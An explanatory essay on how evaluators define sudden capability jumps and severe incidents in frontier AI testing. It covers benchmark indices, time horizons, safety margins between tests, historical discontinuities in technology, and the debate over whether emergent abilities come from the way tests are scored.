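# Defining sudden capability jumps and severe incidents in frontier model evaluation

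## What a definition of an extreme event has to specify

AI companies, research institutes and government bodies test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to learn what these systems can do and whether they need stronger safeguards. Two kinds of extreme event concern evaluators most. A capability jump is a rise in a model's measured ability that is larger than expected from the earlier trend. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm above a severity threshold. Neither term has a single agreed definition, and whether an event qualifies often depends on which definition is used.

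Assessments differed on whether Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far ahead of trend. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the model about seven months ahead of trend on an index of cybersecurity tests (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a graph on which the model was "not actually far off trend", but that graph used Epoch AI's general index, which covers many kinds of test. Both statements can be true, because a model can be further ahead of trend in attacking software than in general ability.

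### What evaluators measure

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's output in a specific context, under specific constraints and usually for a specific purpose. That purpose is normally to inform a decision. In the paper's running example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of a system that might help software developers without security training attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The evaluators start from that decision, identify the people who might do harm, then identify the ability those people lack (here, moving between machines in a network while running malicious code), and only then design a test.

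A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Cybench, for instance, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and a model's score is its average success rate on them. A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability. Epoch AI notes that when scores are near 0% or 100%, models of very different ability look much the same.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids that limit by placing 41 benchmarks on one scale, with higher scores for models that do well on harder tests. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

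A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against that length, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

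The same improvement can sound much larger on one of these scales than on another. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a 9-point gain would mean a horizon about three and a half times as long.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Companies usually describe this level in words. A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed a model at that level for the first time. To make such a description testable, evaluators have to tie it to a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and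 colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company defines the level at which misuse could occur and maps it to a measurable result on a set of tests.

### The five choices

A definition of an extreme event must specify the quantity measured, the baseline, the size of departure from the baseline that counts as extreme, the time window, and the unit (what counts as one event). Two invented cases show how much each choice matters.

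In the invented jump, a company releases a model that scores 159 on a general index. Its previous best model, released three months earlier, scored 150, and scores had been rising by 15 points a year. In the invented incident, a faulty update to an AI agent that orders medicines leads three hospitals to give wrong doses. Fourteen patients are injured over the following 30 days, and nobody dies.

| Choice | Invented jump | Invented incident |
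|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Score on a general index | Patients injured by wrong doses |
| Baseline | Trend of the past two years: 15 points a year | Usual rate with this agent: 2 injuries in 30 days |
| Size of departure | At least 5 points above the trend | At least 10 injuries above the usual rate |
| Time window | The three months since the last release | 30 days from the faulty update |
| Unit | One released model | One faulty update, across all hospitals |

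Both events count under these definitions. The model gained 9 points, 5.25 more than the 3.75 the trend predicted. The hospitals had 14 injuries, 12 more than the 2 they would have expected. Changing a single row can reverse either result.

A definition has to specify the quantity being measured, because an event that is extreme on one measure can be ordinary on another. If the company had used a mathematics index on which the new model gained 4 points, it would have seen ordinary progress, and a hospital regulator who counts only deaths would record nothing. The choice matters even within one field. Epoch AI split cyber ability in two and found that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but that its advance in finding new ones was uncertain. Gekker and colleagues add that a test may not measure what its designers intended. If the software flaw used in a test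 also appeared in the training data, the model may simply recall the answer, and the result is then weak evidence of its capacity for new research.

The baseline is easier to overlook. If an analyst fits the trend to the past year alone and gets 18 points a year, the expected gain becomes 4.5 points, the model is 4.5 points above trend, and its gain no longer counts as a jump. If the hospitals compare the agent with the staff who used to order by hand, and those staff caused 5 injuries a month, the excess falls to 9 and the incident no longer meets the threshold either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanied the model, shows the same sensitivity. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the model at which the analysts let the fitted trend change slope.

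A threshold for the size of a jump means little without knowing the measurement error, though disputes tend to centre on whether the threshold should be 5 points or 10. A 5-point threshold is of little use when a new model's score is uncertain by 5 points. Uncertainty tends to be greatest where a jump would occur, because few benchmarks are hard enough to calibrate a model that has surpassed the others. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its wide error bars on Mythos Preview.

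A longer window can hide a jump. If the company's next models add only 6 points over the following nine months, the gain for the full year is 15 points, which exactly matches the trend. For incidents, a longer window often has the opposite effect. If only 8 of the 14 patients fall ill in the first week, the incident counts as extreme over a 30-day window but not over a seven-day one.

A definition has to specify the unit, because splitting an event can leave each part below the threshold. If the company had released an interim version halfway through the three months, at 154.5, there would have been two steps of 4.5 points, each about 2.6 above trend, and neither would count. If each hospital files its own report, the 14 injuries become 6, 5 and 3, and none reaches 10. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement over the model to there being two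 versions, an early checkpoint and a much stronger one that partner companies received in April. Some of the commentators who saw little difference from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early version.

### Margins and test intervals

Jumps matter in practice because of how companies test. Testing takes time and staff, so companies have tended to test at intervals and to leave a safety margin by acting when a model nears a threshold. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards as its models "approached" its High threshold for biology.

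Suppose a threshold lies at 160 on the index, and the company tests every three months and begins to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches 154. On a trend of 15 points a year, ability rises 3.75 points between tests. A model that scores 153.9, just too low to trigger stronger safeguards, will reach about 157.7 by the next test, still more than 2 points below the threshold. The 6-point margin covers 4.8 months of ordinary progress, so it looks sufficient.

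Now let the next three months bring a 9-point step. The model goes from 153.9 to 162.9. On its latest result the company had no reason to act, and by the next one the model has already passed the threshold. The same happens to any model that last scored between 151 and 154, a stretch that takes about two and a half months to cross at the normal pace. The margin has to satisfy a simple condition:

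margin ≥ (trend rate × test interval) + (largest jump above trend)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 3.75 + 5.25 = 9 points, but the company's margin is 6. Testing every month would reduce the required margin only to 6.5 points. For 6 points to be enough, the company would have to test about every 18 days, and METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

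More frequent testing can deal with acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. If the trend doubled to 30 points a year with no jump, progress between quarterly tests would be 7.5 points, again more than the margin, but testing every two months would cut that to 5. More frequent testing does very little about a jump, for which a company needs a wider margin or safeguards that are ready early.

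Tests before release reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. Under this rule, a model that has jumped a threshold should not reach the public unexamined. However, it can still jump the threshold during training, which leaves the company without the months it would have used to prepare safeguards.

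Google DeepMind's approach explicitly relies on jumps being rare. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability makes no large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They make no such assumption about calendar time. A model trained on far more computing power than its predecessor might therefore look like a jump when ability is plotted against time, even if it is exactly on trend when plotted against inputs. A margin measured in months therefore guards against different surprises than one measured in computing power.

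### How Anthropic's margins changed

Anthropic has used both. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, began in 2023 with a rule based on "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in computing power by the growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient makes a ninefold increase. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2023 rule as requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The policy also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, which works like the 6-point margin above. If a model's effective compute could grow sixfold before the model reached the threshold, a test after a fourfold increase should come in time.

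The arrangement proved hard to carry out. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That is a reasonable defence for a period without jumps, but the purpose of a buffer is to protect against jumps.

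The 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. The stated reason was that the three-month interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes the new wording as weaker. On the hypothetical trend of 15 points a year, scores would rise 7.5 points in six months, exceeding a 6-point margin without any sudden jump.

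Neither rule is still in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A similar duty, with a 30-day limit, covers models in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks. The phrase "significantly more capable" is in effect a definition of a jump. It specifies the unit (one model) and the baseline (the models already analysed), but leaves the quantity and the size to Anthropic's judgement.

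Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which contains its High and Critical levels.

### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues say that a capability threshold should be measurable without great difficulty, correspond closely to the harm in question, and be clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has crossed it. They add that evaluators need tests within some margin of the critical level as well as at it, so that they can see a model approaching. A test that misses a dangerous ability leads to a bad decision, while one that is too strict leads to restrictions on useful models and may make people less willing to trust the evaluators when a real danger appears.

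OpenAI's recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, does well on the first of these demands and less well on the third. It suggests industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

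The most important demand from Gekker and colleagues is that evaluators debate the threshold while they design the test, before the results are in. Once the invented model has scored 159, one evaluator could defend a threshold of 158 and another a threshold of 160, each with respectable reasons and each knowing what the choice meant for the release. When five choices are open instead of one, an analyst who wants a particular verdict can almost always reach it without saying anything false.

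Even a number fixed in advance may not be enough. Epoch AI re-estimates the ECI as new results come in, and scores can shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed, so a company that commits to "160 points" has to say which version of the index it means. A threshold can also stop being useful once models routinely pass it. One of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability asked the model to speed up a piece of training code, with the threshold set at a speed-up of more than 4 times. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 16.5 times and Mythos Preview 52. Recent models had passed the corresponding level on all but one of the automated tests in that group, so these tests could no longer show that a new model fell short. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company conceded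 that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make legible to others.

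## Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

A gain of 5.25 points above trend means little to someone who does not know the index. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, instead measures a jump by how many years early the progress came, so jumps in ships, bombs and chess programs can be compared. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) uses "discontinuity" for abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested.

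### How the calculation works

size in years = (observed value − predicted value) ÷ past yearly rate

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. A new device reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts gets the same answer by converting the full 200-unit gain into 100 years and subtracting the five that have passed. Because the calculation subtracts elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

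For a measure that grows by a steady percentage, the formula applies to the logarithms of the values. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives figures for explosives that allow a rough check. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT, which is one doubling every 500 years. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. That is about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. Using the same rounded figures without logarithms would give about three million years. AI Impacts, with fuller data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

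Setting the past rate takes judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It uses the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch of history that looks like the current trend. When progress speeds up, it adopts the faster rate only after a second fast step, so two rapid steps in a row can both count as jumps.

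A moderate discontinuity is worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and a large one at least 100. AI Impacts also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. Without that label, the size in years can mislead, because a point may lie a century away from the best-guess trend line even when the data are too noisy to trust any line much.

### What the search found

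AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, personal contacts and image searches for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers did not finish investigating about fifty of these. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, in 20 of the trends. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Only ten of the events were both large and robust.

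| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
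| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

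Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust but moderate jumps. The remaining 48 jumped ahead of a trend by ten years or more, but the trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

The biggest numbers in the table reflect slow earlier progress as much as the inventions themselves, because dividing by a rate close to zero makes almost any improvement look like centuries of progress. The choice of measure matters at least as much. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable was no advance in the speed of sending them. Similarly, nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

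### The SS Great Eastern

The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. There is no long data series for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for which the data begin in 1637. The substitution looks fair, because the largest ship in the world three years before the launch, the RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

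The Great Eastern came 416 years early on an exponential trend by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years early by displacement (a ship's weight). The tonnage result implies that the warships had been growing by about 0.43% a year, a rate at which a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries.

The warships' growth was itself speeding up, however, and a hyperbola describes it well:

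tonnage = 1 ÷ (c × year + d)^(1/3)

If this holds, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls along a straight line, as the warship data roughly do. The line reaches zero in about 1869, where the predicted tonnage goes to infinity. The curve therefore predicts ships of any size by then, so a ship of 1858 cannot be more than 11 years ahead of it. The Great Eastern scores 11 years by tonnage and 13 by displacement, and a ship a thousand times as large would have scored about the same. The hyperbola also removes every discontinuity of ten years or more from the warship series, including HMS Warrior of 1860, which drops from 77 years to nine.

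Neither answer is entirely satisfactory. The hyperbola was bound to fail within about a decade, since nobody can build an infinitely large ship, but an analyst in 1858 would have had good reason to prefer it to a curve that fitted less well. The 416 years are how long progress at the old rate would have taken to produce a ship of that size, but other shipbuilders caught up much sooner. The Great Eastern held the record for length until 1899 and for gross tonnage until 1901, a lead of little more than forty years. Nuño Sempere's independent check, *Discontinuous Progress*, used length, by which the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and found a discontinuity of about 40 years.

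### How common jumps are

AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps in them, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Averaged over the trends, such jumps occurred once per thousand years. They made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all progress. Quoting the rate per year can make jumps look negligible, while quoting the share of progress can make them look important. For a company that tests each new model, the share of data points is probably the most relevant figure, because each model adds one point to the series.

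Sparse data can distort the count in either direction. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years early, but AI Impacts suspects that it lacks records of what came before them. The count may also be too low, because AI Impacts excluded points with too little history behind them and studied many trends for only part of their existence. Long ancient periods with poor records also lower the rate per year.

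Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries. After the project, she thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress.

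### DeepMind's argument that large jumps are unlikely

Shah and colleagues rely on this history in their four-premise argument for approximate continuity between inputs and general ability. They accept a sudden improvement if it does not take a model from incapable to reliably capable in one step, if such improvements are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the improvement stays within a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit it.

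The first is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are trying hard to make progress. Research on a heavily funded goal splits into many subproblems. If the goal requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one kind of progress can replace another, total progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, so surprises tend to average out. Researchers also take the easy gains early, which leaves fewer single insights that could transform the field. Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' search as the empirical check on this reasoning.

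General ability has also risen fairly smoothly with scale so far. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. Owen predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points. This accuracy may be good enough to show that general ability has no discontinuity, but a 20-point error could easily hide that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

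Sudden gains happen on individual tasks, though some may come from the way tests are scored. The third premise is that sudden gains are seldom dramatic. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, and in both cases training compute had grown about tenfold or more. However, most such studies change only the scale of the model. A new way of prompting a model or equipping it with tools could produce a larger jump. If outsiders discovered such a method, models already on the market would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

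The last premise is that no specific story about a future jump is convincing. Shah and colleagues make a partial exception for threshold effects. For example, reasoning might have to reach a certain level of coherence before a set of new abilities becomes available all at once. They still give this possibility little weight, because other fields have thresholds too and jumps there are rare.

Thresholds rarely cause jumps, but they contributed to several of the largest ones in AI Impacts' cases. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, so years of gains in speed entered the record for the fastest crossing all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years of progress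 ahead of the ships. Similarly, a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cover the distance at all, and a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could still have forecast the missile jump, so evaluators have reason to track the abilities that a dangerous task depends on as well as success at the task itself.

### Whether technology history is the right comparison

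The historical trends do not directly test DeepMind's first premise, which concerns measures that people work hard to improve. AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The closest evidence is a breakdown by type of measure. The 16 trends about product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts (2015) counts no large discontinuities in the six trends closest to a product's main purpose. Six trends are very few, but this result is in line with DeepMind's premise. It also suggests that a narrow AI benchmark should jump more often than a general index.

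A second difficulty is that AI Impacts measured jumps against time, while DeepMind's claim is about inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so the nuclear jump would look smaller if plotted against spending. The historical record may therefore exaggerate how often progress is out of proportion to inputs. This supports DeepMind's argument, but it is of little use to a company that tests its models at fixed time intervals.

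Others doubt that AI will progress like other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews their arguments. One is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small change in design may bring a large change in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at. Another is that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm, to which AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps. A third is that AI that improves AI might set off a feedback loop, but AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate. It finds the arguments unconvincing, "but not decisively so", and treats the question as open.

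DeepMind takes the feedback loop more seriously. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could produce a large jump in capability when progress is measured in calendar time. They count the AI systems' own work as an input, so they would still call that progress continuous. This makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also rules out less, since capability could surge within weeks without violating it. They also concede that history may be a poor guide after a paradigm change, when researchers would face new problems.

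AI Impacts deliberately leaves out measures that go from zero to a positive number, because the earlier rate of progress was zero and the jump would equal infinitely many years of it. This is the most awkward gap for evaluators, since tests of dangerous abilities often start with every model failing every task. AI Impacts argues that an important novelty would also show up in some broader measure that was already changing. That is plausible for economic output, but less reassuring when a model becomes the first to complete a particular kind of attack.

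### Steps of months and the ten-year line

Ten years of earlier progress is a sensible minimum jump for series that run for centuries, because many of these records have gaps of several years and a smaller jump would often be noise. AI records are short and detailed, so the same threshold excludes nearly all jumps in them.

The rating record for chess programs is long and unusually regular. AI Impacts' likelihood page lists a step of "a bit over five years" of earlier progress in 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study of the same Swedish rating list, reports a four-year step in 2008, apparently the same event. The step is well short of ten years, but the researchers thought it notable because the rest of the series was so smooth. Part of it came from better hardware, since the list's organisers introduced faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Rybka,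 entered the list.

The image-recognition program AlexNet also falls short. In the 2012 ImageNet competition it mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other team since the contest began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no jump of more than ten years, whether it uses the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But the trend comes from only two earlier years, and an error rate cannot go below zero. On a test with a maximum score, a ten-year jump can be impossible however good the new system is. For example, if the best error rate were 25% and falling by 2.5 points a year, a perfect program the next year would be only nine years early.

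It is largely unknown how common smaller steps are in the history of technology. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) provides some evidence from 1.74 million records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, the paper tracks the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counts an advance whenever that level improved by a factor of more than about 1.26 between observations. Of the resulting runs of advances, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the gain on average, compared with the third expected if progress were even. Starting each window with an advance raises that share. The method also doesn't subtract a trend, so these steps are not discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. Still, they suggest that uneven progress is ordinary at this scale, even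 if jumps equal to a century of earlier progress are rare.

The formula itself works well for AI when jumps are measured in months. The hypothetical model in the previous section was 5.25 points above a trend of 15 points a year, or 4.2 months early. To be ten years early, it would have had to be 150 points above the trend, which is more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, so ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. A model with a one-hour horizon would have to be followed by one that could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 70 years of working time. A ten-year jump would also be longer than METR's record, which begins in 2019.

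Delays in safeguards are also measured in months. The hypothetical company's 6-point margin equaled 4.8 months of normal progress, but three of those months could pass between its quarterly tests. A jump of more than 1.8 months could therefore carry a model past the threshold before the company had begun to prepare. AI Impacts would not have recorded a jump as small as the lead Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks, but even the low end of that estimate, three months, would have exceeded the company's remaining 1.8 months.

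## Jumps that depend on how a test is scored

AI Impacts left out measures that start at zero, yet many of the best-known jumps in language models are on such measures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The baseline in this definition is smaller models instead of an earlier period. Size means either the computation used in training or the number of parameters, the values that training sets.

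### The early cases

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples of sudden jumps. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. When Google's program-writing models doubled in size, the share of their attempts that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

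Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages. One task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all tasks changes slowly. They warn that harmful abilities could appear the same way, with no sign of them in smaller models.

The model size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM beat random guessing with 62 billion parameters, although two larger models, LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A claim that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones therefore applies to one family of models trained in one way.

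### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. A model may improve smoothly while its score jumps, because the score gives credit only when everything is right. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model has to get all of them right, and the steps are independent and equally hard:

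chance of completing the task = (success rate per step)^32

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed, if the attempt ends at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

The model in the last row is only 9 percentage points better at each step than the one in the first row, but it completes the task more than twenty times as often. The completion rate is roughly e^(−32 × error rate), so it rises steeply once the model's errors fall to about one per task. With an error rate of 1 in 32, the model completes 36% of its attempts. On a task ten times as long, it would need an error rate of 1 in 320 to do the same.

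Schaeffer and colleagues start their own version from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters and an answer that is L tokens long:

loss = (N ÷ c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative

chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ e^(−L × loss)

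None of these lines contains a jump, but the last can appear to have one when plotted against model size. If the evaluator instead counts the incorrect tokens, the expected number is about L × (1 − e^(−loss)), which falls gradually. The derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

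The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic look much less abrupt. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Some of the remaining abruptness comes from the gap in model size, since the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the next one in the example.

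Small tests add to the effect. A model that gets 30% of tokens right will produce a correct four-token answer 0.8% of the time. On a 50-question test, it has a two-in-three chance of scoring zero, and if it does, the evaluator will conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

### What the experiments found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often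 than chance.

They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergence. Two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This suggests that the scoring method may produce the jumps, but a popular method would account for many of them whatever their cause. The 92% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all tests that use these two methods.

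The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so the researchers could rescore them. When they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A family of small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved smoothly in average error, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen limit. Networks that classified handwritten characters also appeared to improve suddenly when they had to get every character in a group right. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump reported in language models. The researchers explicitly leave open the possibility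 that language models have emergent abilities.

They also worry that, among so many curves, a few will look like jumps by chance. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 possible combinations, although BIG-Bench doesn't apply every method to every task.

### Transitions that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A slight shift in the model's probabilities can make the correct option the most probable one, which raises the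 score for that question from zero to one.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. When they plotted scores against training loss instead of size, the three models followed the same curve. Scores on eight sets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in both languages), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

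On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability of the correct option, which can change smoothly. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they explain convincingly that a model can improve this score by becoming less confident, without knowing any more answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option averages a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability grew smoothly.

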